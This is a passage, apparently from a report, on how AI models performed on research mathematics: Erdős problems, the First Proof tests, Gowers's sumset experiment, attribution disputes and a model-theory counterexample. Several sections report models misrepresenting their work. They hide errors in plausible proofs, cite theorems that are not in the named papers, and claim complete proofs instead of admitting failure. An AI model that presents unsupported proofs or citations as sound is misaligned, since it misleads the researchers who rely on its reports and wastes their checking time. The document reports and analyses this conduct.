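The rates from December 2025 also went out of date quickly. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits OpenAI's publicly available models, from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.6 Pro, with many more Erdős problems. It also lists three Erdős problems among the ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026 from its then-unreleased model Astra, and Liu notes that all ten came with Lean proofs. But failures were still common. The 372 families of results that OpenAI published that October came from about 4,000 attempted problems, so more than nine in ten attempts led to nothing that the company chose to release.

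## First Proof: ten research questions set in February 2026

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a public test of ten questions from their own unpublished research. Hamkins would bring a question of his own, so this test is much closer to his situation than the Erdős results, which came from long lists of other people's problems.

### Ten questions and about a week

The eleven mathematicians explain in *First Proof* that they had already answered every question, with proofs of about five pages or less. They had never posted the proofs online or described them in a talk, so a model couldn't answer correctly just by finding a forgotten paper. They published the questions, posted the proofs in encrypted form, and gave anyone interested about a week to try before releasing the proofs on 13 February. They asked for full transcripts but set no marking scheme.

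They also wanted evidence that didn't come from AI companies. Daniel Spielman of Yale, one of the eleven, complained in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that their employees write almost all the papers about using LLMs, which he said "comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

Most of the questions were lemmas, the smaller results that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem. A lemma is a natural task to give a collaborator, since it is new and needed for the research, and a specialist can often prove it in days or weeks. By contrast, Olympiad setters design their problems to fit into an exam, and everyone who has tried to solve a famous open problem has failed.

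The test was still easier than real research in one respect, because the setters had worked out exactly what to ask and knew that a short proof existed. In his own research, Hamkins often wouldn't know exactly what to ask or whether a short proof existed. None of the ten questions was in set theory.

### Why the score was five, six or eight

Before publishing the questions, the organisers gave the best public models one attempt at each. Other people then had a week to do better. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports the main groups' results, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists which questions its model probably got right.

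| Who tried | Questions solved | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers, with public models | 2 | None after the question |
| Amateurs and mathematicians, with public models | 1 more | Nobody checked |
| OpenAI, with an unreleased model | 5 (questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) | Some, described below |
| Google DeepMind, with Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed | None, according to Google |

The two companies' models together solved as many as eight questions, at least partially. If all these counts are right, both models solved three of the questions, only OpenAI's solved another two, and only Aletheia solved another three. Reports of five, six or eight solved questions may therefore describe the same week, with five for OpenAI's model, six for Aletheia and eight for the two combined. OpenAI at first believed that its answer to question 2 was correct, but withdrew it after reading the organisers'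 commentary and other people's analysis.

OpenAI's model, which was still in training, solved questions 9 and 10 first, then question 6, and question 4 two days later. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT. For some questions, they picked the best of several attempts. Staff could do all of this without supplying a mathematical idea, but knowing which strategy is worth retrying is a large part of research. OpenAI conceded that the process wasn't as clean as a controlled test.

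There is no official count of correct answers because, as Nature reported, the organisers never formally verified the results. They had planned to let mathematicians discuss the answers on a message board, but according to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some answers were nearly impossible to check. The six answers credited to Aletheia are those that Liu describes as accepted by a majority of assessors, though proofs are not usually judged correct by majority opinion.

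### Thousands of pages of garbage

Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who later checked the unit-distance proof, told Scientific American that the models had done better than he expected. He said they had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", using the same word as Hamkins for such output.

Litt said the errors were hard to find. A model would cite a published result in a stronger form than the one proved, or bury the crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. He said students make errors too, but they aren't trying to, whereas the models are "not very honest". He may not have meant that the models intend to deceive. If training rewards proofs that get past a checker, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that checkers miss.

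Question 7, for example, asks whether a certain kind of infinite symmetry group can be the fundamental group of a particular sort of closed space. The fundamental group records the different ways to travel around a space and return to the start. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares a valid answer from Aletheia with an invalid one. The invalid answer contained two proofs. The first had a fatal, well-hidden error about multiplicity, and the second relied on the first.

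GPT-5.4 had trouble identifying precisely what was wrong with the second proof. An AI checker was likely to flag an assumption about the groups instead, even though specialists in the area routinely make that assumption. To find out whether their checker could locate the real error, the researchers had to shorten the proof and state the assumption explicitly. A checker can therefore reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason, and a mathematician who follows its advice will repair the wrong step.

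### Litt's forecast and his own experiments

The results prompted Litt to write an essay about the future of mathematics. He imagined a library, written by superintelligent AIs, that contains every possible proof. Mathematicians who lived there could never prove anything new, but he thought they would be delighted and get straight to work, because their job is to understand things. He also now expected to lose a bet he had made in March 2025, at odds of three to one. He had bet that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write papers by itself as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts.

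Litt's *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work* (April 2026) describes how AI models had done in his own research. With his co-authors Krämer and Maculan, he was studying the surface formed by all the straight lines inside a cubic threefold, a three-dimensional shape given by an equation of degree three. They had shown without AI that a linear map associated with this surface has rank 50 or 51, where the rank is the number of independent directions in the map's output. They didn't need to know which for their paper, but it was a natural question.

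No model could correctly compute that the rank is at least 50 without help, although ChatGPT from version 5.2 and Claude Opus from version 4.5 could do it with some guidance. Neither the models nor the three mathematicians, who tried for an hour or two, could prove that the rank is at most 50. The mathematicians then worked out some examples, which suggested a geometric reason why the rank would be less than 51. They stated this as a conjecture and asked Gemini Deep Think to prove or disprove it. Its argument combined several fairly obscure facts about cubic threefolds and was essentially correct, so the rank is 50.

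Litt says finding the right conjecture took the human authors substantial work, and that existing tools seem unable to do it on their own. Many similar attempts to improve the paper failed and produced dozens of pages of incorrect arguments, which were "difficult and unpleasant to sort through".

In another experiment, in December 2025, Litt gave the new GPT-5.2 Pro a draft that only sketched the proofs of two lemmas, and raced it to fill them in. He finished first, but both of the model's proofs were essentially correct, and he preferred its treatment of one step to his own and used it instead. Expanding a sketch is much easier than finding a proof, but mathematicians spend a lot of time on it.

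### Two rounds with referees

The organisers, Abouzaid and colleagues, ran the next test themselves, using ten new problems with proofs of up to eight pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The team accepted only publicly available models but allowed them to run inside a harness, which is software that calls a model many times and has it check its own work. Thirty expert referees marked the anonymised answers as they would journal submissions. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

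They held a third round in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages. This time the referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could score lower than no answer. A score of 0.5 counted as correct. First Proof (2026) reports the scores of the best and worst systems, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the rest.

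| System | Passed in June | Correct in October |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI's model, one request per problem | 5 (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro) | 7 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| UCLA Moonshot, an academic harness | 5 | Not entered |
| Momus, a Princeton harness | 1 | Not entered |
| MerLean, an academic harness | Not entered | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Not entered | 3 |
| Humanize, built on an open-weight model | Not entered | 0 |

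The June and October problems were different, and the rules differed slightly, so the rise between them is only a rough measure of progress. ProofCouncil also lost an answer in June to a technical fault, on a problem its main underlying model solved by itself. Still, every October problem had at least one correct answer. Humanize, whose underlying model anyone can download, made major errors in every answer it submitted, and reviewers generally found it less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

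June's first problem was the closest to Hamkins's field. It came from computability theory, the branch of logic that studies what a program can calculate. The problem was whether a certain kind of infinite structure exists. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński had taken several days to find one. Three of the four systems also found one, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer cost $13. The fourth tried to prove that no such structure exists. A logician who had put this question to one of the three successful models in May 2026 would have got real help, but two of the three correct answers failed to mention closely related earlier work, and the referees considered this omission serious.

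### One question, one good answer and one bad one

June's third problem needs no advanced mathematics to state. Suppose you divide one dollar among several bets. Each bet wins independently with probability p, and you keep the money you staked on the winning bets. On average you keep p dollars. For which values of p is the probability of keeping at least p dollars at least p, however you divide the money?

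With a single bet, the probability is exactly p. With two equal bets and p between 1/2 and 1, both have to win, which has probability p² and is too small. With three equal bets and p between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two have to win. If p is 0.4, that happens with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

which is less than 0.4. So the inequality fails everywhere above 1/3 except at 1/2 and 1.

It holds when p = 1/k for a whole number k. To see this, we can paint each bet one of k colours at random and let the red ones win. The bets add up to one dollar, so the bets of at least one colour always add up to 1/k of it or more. Every colour has the same chance of this, so red's chance is at least 1/k.

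That leaves the other values below 1/3. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, could prove the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They did so by connecting it to a conjecture about sums of numbers that has been open for almost 40 years.

ProofCouncil's answer gave the counterexamples for p above 1/3, proved the case p = 1/k, and added a family that appears to be new, p = 2/k for k ≥ 6. It omitted the connection to the old conjecture and was not presented as settling every value of p. All three referees accepted it with minor revisions.

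ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer looked better because it covered the whole range from 0 to 1/3. It relied on two lemmas, but neither was in the paper cited for it, and even a slightly weaker form of the first would imply a version of another open conjecture. The rest of the argument was straightforward and seemed correct, so a reader who didn't check the citations would have found little to object to. The UCLA harness used a similar pair of lemmas, and the referees constructed a counterexample to the first of that pair.

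The prompt may have contributed. OpenAI had instructed the model not to return until it had a complete proof, which gave it little encouragement to admit failure. Some other answers that June did include such an admission. On a geometry problem that nobody solved, ProofCouncil proved part of the result and made very clear that it hadn't proved the rest. On the same problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

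### What it costs to read a wrong proof

Guth would have spotted that error at once, but most of the others took longer to find. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the answers tended to explain routine steps in great detail and skim over the hardest ones, often with an appeal to "standard arguments". In one answer about random processes, the model cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error they thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate. The referees of another answer spent a long time on a supposedly known fact that turned out not to be in the literature. They decided it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.

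The 30 referees met for two days in June to read 39 answers, 17 of which passed. Each answer had two or three readers, so one reading took roughly half to three-quarters of a working day. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answers cost about $12 each.

A simple model shows when it is worth asking. Let T be the time a mathematician would need to prove a lemma alone, c the time needed to check an answer, and q the chance that the answer is correct. If a wrong answer contains nothing useful, asking saves time on average only when

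q × T > c

Suppose that c is 0.6 days. At ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's success rate in June, q = 0.5, asking saves time on average if the lemma would otherwise take more than 1.2 days. At 2%, about Aletheia's success rate on the Erdős problems in December 2025, the lemma would have to take more than 30 days.

The human effort behind the June problems varied a great deal. Sucharit Sarkar and colleagues needed only three or four hours for the one about matchings, so checking an answer could take longer than finding one. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had put four or five months of serious effort into theirs, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved for $11.

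A system can also save its reader work by withholding doubtful answers. In October, Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. Its reader would have had two wrong proofs to catch, compared with three from GPT-6 Astra, but would also have received four fewer correct ones. Correct answers still took effort to read. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, and the referees gave a third of ProofCouncil's answers a negative average score for how clearly they explained the mathematics.

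## Who supplies the ideas: Timothy Gowers's test of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

The later First Proof rounds barred anyone from helping the systems, so the people who entered the problems can't have supplied the ideas in the correct answers. Mathematicians who use a chatbot in their own work have no such rule, and Hamkins suspected that they had supplied the ideas themselves in the successes he had heard about. Gowers's blog post of 8 May, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), is detailed enough to test that suspicion. He describes what he asked for, reports how long most of the replies took, to the second, and names the people who checked the results.

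Gowers won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 1998. The problems he chose were close to his own field, so he could easily have given the model an idea, and he was well placed to notice if he had.

### How large do the numbers have to be?

Gowers took the problems from Nathanson's *Diversity, equity, and inclusion for problems in additive number theory* (2026), the text of a talk about questions that most number theorists have neglected. He chose this kind of paper because a mathematician who introduces a new quantity can ask far more questions about it than anyone has time to work on, so some of them are probably not very hard. Supervisors used to give such questions to students starting out in research.

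If A is a set of whole numbers, its sumset A + A consists of every number you can get by adding two members of A or adding a member to itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has seven sums, the numbers from 0 to 6. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} has ten, because no two pairs give the same total. Seven and ten are the fewest and most sums a set of four numbers can have, and {0, 1, 2, 4} and {0, 1, 2, 5} have eight and nine. In general, a set of k numbers has between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2 sums, and every size in that range occurs.

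Nathanson wanted to know how large the numbers in A have to be to achieve all these sizes. For k = 4, the sets above use no number larger than 6. He had proved that the numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 are always enough, but that limit is 15 for four numbers and more than a million for 20. He asked whether a polynomial limit (one that grows like a fixed power of k) would be enough.

The power can't be less than 2. If every member of A is between 0 and N, every sum is between 0 and 2N, so there are at most 2N + 1 sums. The largest sumset has k(k + 1)/2 elements, so N has to be at least about k²/4.

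### The session

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took 17 minutes and 5 seconds to find a construction with a limit proportional to k², which is the best possible apart from the constant. It combined a run of evenly spaced numbers, which has few sums, with a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum. One extra number near the run allows fine adjustments. Gowers thinks, without having checked too carefully, that Nathanson's proof amounts to the same construction with powers of 2 as the Sidon set, which is why its numbers get so large. ChatGPT used a much more compact Sidon set, of a kind mathematicians already knew. Gowers checked ChatGPT's argument. The model then easily solved a variant of the problem in which the two numbers being added have to be different.

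Next he asked about sums of h numbers instead of two. This is harder, partly because some sizes never occur. For instance, a set of three numbers can have seven, nine or ten different sums of three members, but Nathanson proved that it can't have eight. Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, had worked out exactly which sizes occur once k is large enough for a given h. He did this on a summer research programme for undergraduates and published it as Rajagopal (2025), *Possible Sizes of Sumsets*. His constructions also used numbers that grow exponentially with k, and Gowers asked ChatGPT to tighten them.

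| What Gowers asked for | Time taken | What he got |
|---|---|---|
| A better limit for sums of h numbers | 16 min 41 s | A limit exponential in k^α, for any α above 1/2, instead of in k |
| A write-up | 47 min 39 s | A paper that Rajagopal thought looked correct |
| A polynomial limit | 13 min 33 s | An optimistic plan, with a couple of technical statements still to check |
| A check of those statements | 9 min 12 s | The completed check |
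| A write-up | 31 min 40 s | A paper that Rajagopal called almost certainly correct |

The five replies took just under two hours in total, two-thirds of it spent on write-ups. Gowers describes about nine requests, including those for the earlier problems, and four of the nine were for write-ups. That is far less than the "huge amount of interaction" that Hamkins imagined.

Gowers didn't check the results for general h himself, because he would first have had to read Rajagopal's paper carefully. He sent the first write-up to Nathanson, who forwarded it to Rajagopal. Nobody mentions a check in Lean, so confidence in the polynomial limit depended at first on Rajagopal alone, though he knew the method best. Gowers says Rajagopal vouched for the ideas as well as the individual lines.

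### Where the key idea came from

Rajagopal explains the proof in a guest section of the post. He calls the first improvement a routine modification of his work, but the polynomial limit impressed him. It depended on an idea he says he would be very proud to have had "after a week or two of pondering".

His own constructions needed sets with fewer distinct sums than the maximum, by an amount he could control. Powers of 4 have this property. Suppose we add four numbers at a time, with repeats allowed, from the set 0, 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024. Both 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 and 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 equal 4, so there is one fewer distinct sum. The same thing happens with 4 and 16, with 16 and 64, and so on. There are five such coincidences, so the set has exactly five sums fewer than the maximum. The drawback is that the numbers grow exponentially as the set gets bigger.

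ChatGPT's sets keep the coincidences but break up the chain. Start with some numbers u₁, u₂, u₃ that produce no coincidences among themselves, and add four times each of them, along with 0:

{0, u₁, u₂, u₃, 4u₁, 4u₂, 4u₃}

Each u gives one coincidence, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0, so this set is three sums short of the maximum. A chain of the same length gives about twice as many coincidences, but the proof doesn't need that many. Since no pair has to be larger than the one before it, the numbers needn't grow exponentially.

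ChatGPT imposed a strong condition on the starting numbers, requiring that no coincidences occur among sums of up to h² of them. The condition is needed because a member such as 4u counts as four copies of u, so a sum of h members can contain up to h² copies of the starting numbers. Mathematicians have known how to build such sets, with numbers of polynomial size, since work by Singer in 1938 and by Bose and Chowla in 1963. As far as Rajagopal could tell, using them in this way was new, and he calls it "quite ingenious". Once the new sets replace the old ones, the rest of the proof is almost identical to his.

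But Rajagopal also supplied the question that led to the idea. He had asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether there were sets with sumset sizes similar to those of the powers but containing numbers of only polynomial size. Gowers is less specific in his own list of steps. He writes that Rajagopal and ChatGPT had both speculated a little about what a polynomial limit would need, and that he then asked ChatGPT to try for one. He paraphrases this request, so it is unclear how much of Rajagopal's thinking he passed on.

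Gowers is right that he made no serious mathematical contribution, but another mathematician, Rajagopal, had made one by identifying the exact obstacle, which is often a large part of solving a problem. The Decoder therefore went too far in reporting that the model had worked "with zero human help". However, Rajagopal says he had no idea whether such sets existed or how to begin constructing them, so the answer can't have come from him.

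### A chapter of a PhD

Gowers judged the result for general h to be at the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD". He wouldn't call it amazing, because it leaned very heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. But a PhD student would have needed quite a bit of time to digest Rajagopal's paper and look for places to improve it.

During the session, Gowers had thought the main difficulty with general h was that nobody knew which sizes a construction had to achieve, a belief he also corrects in the post. Rajagopal told him that this wasn't really the difficulty, because Rajagopal's paper settles the matter when k is large, and a proof of a polynomial limit can assume that k is large. The hard part is that sums of more numbers need constructions with more adjustable parts. Gowers's misunderstanding makes it even less likely that he steered the model to the solution.

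Others have since used the result. Rajagopal worked out an explicit upper limit of about k^(10h³), using a more efficient choice of starting numbers than ChatGPT's. Shin (2026), in *Iterated-sumset spectra*, cites this as the known limit when h is fixed and k grows. There is still a lot of room for improvement, since for sums of three numbers this limit is about k^270, while the best lower limit that Rajagopal mentions is of order k³. Nathanson (2026), in *A problem on sumset sizes of sets of lattice points*, still listed the exact value as an open problem in July.

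One session can't show how often ChatGPT would succeed, especially since Gowers picked problems he expected to be fairly gentle. He also didn't know how far his experience would carry over to other fields. Combinatorialists tend to start from a definite question and reason back from it. In other areas, mathematicians often start from a group of related ideas and see where they lead, so they have to tell interesting observations from dull ones. He wasn't sure how well LLMs would do that.

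### Why so many of the successes are counterexamples

By August there were much bigger successes to explain. On 1 August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten Astra results, two of which matter most for Gowers's analysis. One is the first example of a group that isn't sofic. A group is an algebraic structure that can describe symmetries, and a sofic group is one that finite systems of rearrangements can approximate as closely as you like. The other result is about colouring the link between every two people at a party. With two colours, six people are enough to guarantee three whose links all match. OpenAI's model proved that as the number of colours increases, the number of people needed to guarantee such a trio grows faster than any exponential.

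In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) notes that almost all the most famous problems LLMs had solved, including the unit-distance conjecture, were solved with examples or counterexamples. The Next Web put this observation in a headline, *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. Gowers rejects the obvious explanation, that LLMs have a special talent for finding counterexamples.

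Gowers argues that there is no clear logical category of "counterexample" for a model to be good at. Vinogradov proved that there is a point beyond which every odd number is the sum of three primes. A result that Gluskin proved in 1981 about high-dimensional spaces has a very similar logical form, but people would call only Gluskin's result an example. Whether people call something a counterexample also depends on what they expected. Gowers had once worked on the colouring problem and looked for the kind of construction that the model found, so for him it was just an example.

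Mathematicians also routinely look for objects when proving general theorems. To prove that everything with property P also has property Q, a mathematician may look for a third property that follows from P and implies Q. A special talent for finding things ought to help there. LLMs have proved hard general theorems, but up to August these had mostly been less impressive than their best counterexamples.

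Gowers attributes this to LLMs knowing a great deal of mathematics and being able to keep trying after a huge number of failed attempts. These strengths suit some ways of finding an example, such as trying all the standard ones or choosing an object at random and proving that it probably works. They help less when a mathematician would make a rough guess, work out what is wrong with it and improve it, many times over, because this requires a "nose" for whether the work is getting anywhere.

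Suppose a proof takes six steps, with ten plausible choices at each. That gives a million routes, and a fast enough program can try them all. A 12-step proof has a million million, which may be too many. But a mathematician who can reliably dismiss eight of the ten choices at every step has only 2¹², or 4,096, routes left.

Gowers admits that the evidence for this explanation is informal. Experts often told him that a solution had amazed them at first, but that on closer inspection they thought a suitable person could have found it quite easily with the right small hint. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, its suggestions often looked promising until he thought about them carefully. Its replies also included claims to have reduced his problem to a narrower one, which sounded good until this had happened five times without obvious progress. He suggests that a model may learn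 little about judging an approach from published proofs, because they leave out the dead ends.

Hamkins would probably recognise those conversations, which took place more than seven months after his interview and with a much stronger model. But Gowers doesn't expect the weakness to last. He would consider it overcome if an LLM produced a proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which is about large collections of points with no three in a line. That solution used a method completely different from anything he had thought of trying, and other mathematicians quickly found new uses for it.

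### The complaint about uncredited arguments

If LLMs succeed by combining what is already known, somebody should be able to say where the pieces came from. Mathematicians did so within days for two of OpenAI's ten results.

One result lowers the best known limit on how tightly equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. The standard approach, due to Cohn and Elkies, derives such a limit from a function with certain properties. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026), Steve Miller of Yeshiva University objects that OpenAI presented applying the Mellin transform, a classical tool for analysing functions, to the Cohn–Elkies functions as its first new step. He and a collaborator had already done this in a paper posted in 2016, which OpenAI didn't cite. Miller noticed the problem on the second page and didn't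 look much further.

Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the proof hinges on this argument. Miller, who was "deeply impressed" by the result, makes the argument sound less central in his statement. He compares OpenAI to an academic who proves something stunning while plagiarising less critical details.

Miller thinks his paper must have been in the model's training data, and asks what else could explain the similarity. The model might have worked out the step independently, since both tools were well known, and the similarity alone doesn't show which happened. Either way, OpenAI should have cited the paper. People at the company helped prepare the manuscripts, and Miller found that a web search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned his paper as the first hit.

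The complaint about the non-sofic group is milder. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in their paper. He objected mainly to the announcement, which said that all ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The two papers showed that people had been making progress.

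OpenAI changed that wording. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper that week. The statement didn't address Miller's complaint, which was about credit. On 16 August he added that OpenAI had still not replied to him. The announcement's paragraph on honest attribution was about not claiming human authorship for a machine's proof, and it didn't mention credit for earlier papers.

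The problem continued after August. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, says the papers OpenAI released in October contain "some tremendous ideas" but are atrociously written and violate mathematicians' expectations about attribution.

### What Hamkins's suspicion covered

Hamkins suspected that the ideas came from the person at the keyboard, whereas Miller and Fournier-Facio say the ideas came from published papers. Even if they are completely right, it doesn't follow that anyone at OpenAI fed the model the ideas, and neither of them suggests this.

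But nobody outside OpenAI can rule it out. The company says its system generated the mathematical arguments, but Willison (2026) points out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it published neither the prompts nor the number of problems on which the model failed. Gowers's much smaller result is better evidence on this point because he describes what he asked and Rajagopal explains what each side contributed.

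Gowers contributed no ideas for the proof. Rajagopal had posed a precise question, and most of the method came from his published paper. The starting numbers with no coincidences came from older papers. The idea of pairing each of them with a multiple of itself, to imitate the powers, appears to have been ChatGPT's own. Nobody can be certain, because a similar argument might be in the training data, but the person best placed to recognise it as borrowed thought it was original.

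Gowers also considers the reverse of what Hamkins suspected. He imagines a mathematician who usefully guides an LLM to the solution of a major problem, but the LLM has the main ideas and does all the technical work. He doesn't think people would regard that as a major achievement by the mathematician.

Whether a model's ideas are borrowed matters a great deal for credit, but less for whether the model helps. Gowers points out that much good human mathematics combines existing knowledge and techniques. Such combinations can also surprise the mathematicians whose work they draw on. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper behind the non-sofic group, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". When ChatGPT worked from Rajagopal's own paper, it gave him a construction that he hadn't known how to begin. That counts against Fridman's remark to Hamkins that an expert whose answers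 were in the training data was essentially talking to himself.

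## AI results in logic and set theory, August to October 2026

Gowers didn't know how far his experience in combinatorics applied to other fields, and Hamkins works in logic. Between August and October 2026, AI models settled two well-known questions in logic, one in model theory, the study of which structures satisfy a given list of axioms, and the other in set theory. Two specialists got the model theory answer by prompting ChatGPT, then wrote it up. OpenAI released the set theory answer along with hundreds of other papers, and a set theorist well known for his interest in the problem declined to read it.

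### What the stable forking conjecture said

Hart, Kim and Pillay proposed the stable forking conjecture in 1996. Freitag and Mutchnik refuted it in *A counterexample to the stable forking conjecture*, a preprint of 31 August 2026.

A formula in x and y has the order property if there are infinite lists a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … such that the formula is true of aᵢ and bⱼ exactly when i > j. In the whole numbers, "x is greater than y" has this property because we can let aᵢ and bᵢ both be i. A formula without the order property, such as "x is twice y", is called stable. If "x is twice y" had the order property, a₂ and a₃ would both be twice b₁, and a₃ would also be twice b₂. Then b₁ and b₂ would be equal, so a₂ would be twice b₂, but the formula has to be false of a₂ and b₂.

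A theory is a list of axioms, and it is stable if all its formulas are stable. Pure model theory was mostly about stable theories from the 1970s to the 1990s. Simple theories are a larger class that excludes a different pattern, in which a formula has an endlessly branching tree of objects. For each branch, some x could satisfy the formula for all the objects along it, but for some fixed number k, no x could satisfy it for k objects that branch off from the same place. The theory of the fractions in their usual order is not simple, because the fractions allow such a tree. Every interval contains endlessly many separate smaller intervals, and so does each of those.

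The random graph is an infinite network of points and links that contains a copy of every countable network. Its theory is simple but not stable, because the relation "x is linked to y" has the order property.

Forking is a general notion of dependence, modelled on the way one vector can depend on others. In a simple theory, a statement about x and b forks if we can swap b for endlessly many lookalikes, which the theory can't tell apart from b, so that for some number k no x satisfies the statement for k of them at once. "x is twice b" forks, because nothing is twice two different vectors. An object a depends on b if some statement that forks is true of them. (The full definition also allows for a background set of objects that we already know about.)

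In the random graph, the formula "x is linked to b" is unstable, but it doesn't fork, because one point can be linked to all of b's lookalikes. A point depends on b only if it is b, and "x = b" is a stable formula. So dependence in this theory doesn't involve the unstable formula.

Hart, Kim and Pillay conjectured that in every simple theory, whenever a depends on b, some stable formula shows it. If they had been right, model theorists could have understood dependence in simple theories through stable formulas, which they already knew well. Several people proved special cases, but in July 2026 Mutchnik's *Reducing stable forking dependence to finitely many pregeometries* quoted two specialists' remark that "there is not much progress" on the conjecture.

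### Scalars that don't commute

The counterexample is an infinite-dimensional vector space whose scalars, the numbers by which one can multiply a vector, are unusual. Their construction starts with a symbol Xᵢ for each point i of a random graph whose points are in two groups, with links only between the groups. If two points are in different groups and have no link, changing the order of their symbols changes the sign of the product, so XᵢXⱼ = −XⱼXᵢ. Otherwise the symbols commute, so XᵢXⱼ = XⱼXᵢ. Sums, products and fractions of the symbols then give a number system in which one can divide by anything except zero.

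The difficulty is deciding how much of this number system formulas can refer to. If multiplication by each scalar is a separate fixed operation, the theory is stable, so it can't be a counterexample. If formulas can refer to the scalars freely, the theory isn't simple. Freitag and Mutchnik use a language in between, where formulas can refer to the points of the graph, the links, and the multiplication of a vector by a point's symbol, but not to the scalars in general. They trace the idea to a thesis by Kasal about a related structure.

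In this structure, two collections of objects depend on each other if they share points of the graph or if the spans of their vectors share a non-zero vector. Spans can overlap in ordinary linear algebra too, but a small calculation shows that here whether they overlap can depend on the links in the graph.

Let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be linearly independent vectors. For each point i in the first group, let Aᵢ be the plane spanned by e₁ + Xᵢe₂ and e₃ + Xᵢe₄. For each point j in the second group, let Bⱼ be the plane spanned by e₁ + Xⱼe₃ and e₂ + Xⱼe₄.

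1. Every vector in Aᵢ has the form s e₁ + sXᵢ e₂ + t e₃ + tXᵢ e₄, where s and t are scalars.
2. Every vector in Bⱼ has the form p e₁ + q e₂ + pXⱼ e₃ + qXⱼ e₄, where p and q are scalars.
3. If the two are the same vector, the first three terms give p = s, q = sXᵢ and t = sXⱼ.
4. The last term gives tXᵢ = qXⱼ, which is now sXⱼXᵢ = sXᵢXⱼ.

If i and j are linked, step 4 is true for every s, and the planes share a line. If they aren't, the two sides have opposite signs, so s is 0 and the planes meet only at zero.

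The random graph contains points i₁, i₂, … and j₁, j₂, … such that iₘ is linked to jₙ exactly when m > n, so dependence follows the pattern that stability forbids. Suppose each of these dependences could be shown by some stable formula. A standard argument lets us choose the points uniformly enough that one formula works whenever m > n. That formula must be false in all other cases, because there is no dependence in them. It therefore has the order property, so it isn't stable.

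When scalars commute, step 4 is always true, so the planes always overlap. Freitag and Mutchnik say that people had assumed overlaps between spaces couldn't produce the order property. Ziegler had also asked whether the conjecture holds for groups of objects whenever it holds for single ones, and their structure shows that it need not.

### What ChatGPT and the two authors each did

Freitag and Mutchnik call the theorem "an AI-generated result". They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, through ChatGPT, to construct a counterexample, and gave it a detailed series of prompts about the restrictions it would have to satisfy. For instance, they told the model how to prove that the theory was simple. Kim and Pillay had shown that a theory is simple if it has a notion of independence with certain properties, and that this notion is then the one forking defines, so the model could look for a notion with those properties.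 Freitag and Mutchnik also limited the search to structures of infinite rank (rank is a measure of complexity, somewhat like dimension), because Mutchnik's July paper had left little room for a counterexample of finite rank.

This is partly what Hamkins suspected of his colleagues' successes. The authors knew where a counterexample couldn't be and how the proof would probably have to go, and a user without that knowledge couldn't have written the prompts. But specialists had known many of the restrictions on a counterexample for years without finding one, and Freitag and Mutchnik think it unlikely that anyone would have found this one soon without generative AI.

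The paper's arguments are based on proofs that ChatGPT generated from Freitag's account. The authors then wrote the proofs of the relevant facts and some of the setup themselves, using AI only for proofreading, so the paper doesn't read like a chatbot's answer. It begins with familiar stable examples and explains which feature of them changes. When a standard textbook calls the proof of a lemma "straightforward", the authors remark that it doesn't seem that way to them and write it out in a footnote. The First Proof referees had complained that AI answers did the opposite, appealing to "standard arguments" at the hardest steps.

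### Pieces and members

In October, OpenAI's model settled a question about the Partition Principle. The principle is that if you divide a set into non-empty pieces that don't overlap, there are never more pieces than the set has members. More formally, if a function f maps a set A onto a set B, so that every member of B is f(a) for some a in A, then there is a one-to-one function g from B into A.

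It follows from the Axiom of Choice in two lines:

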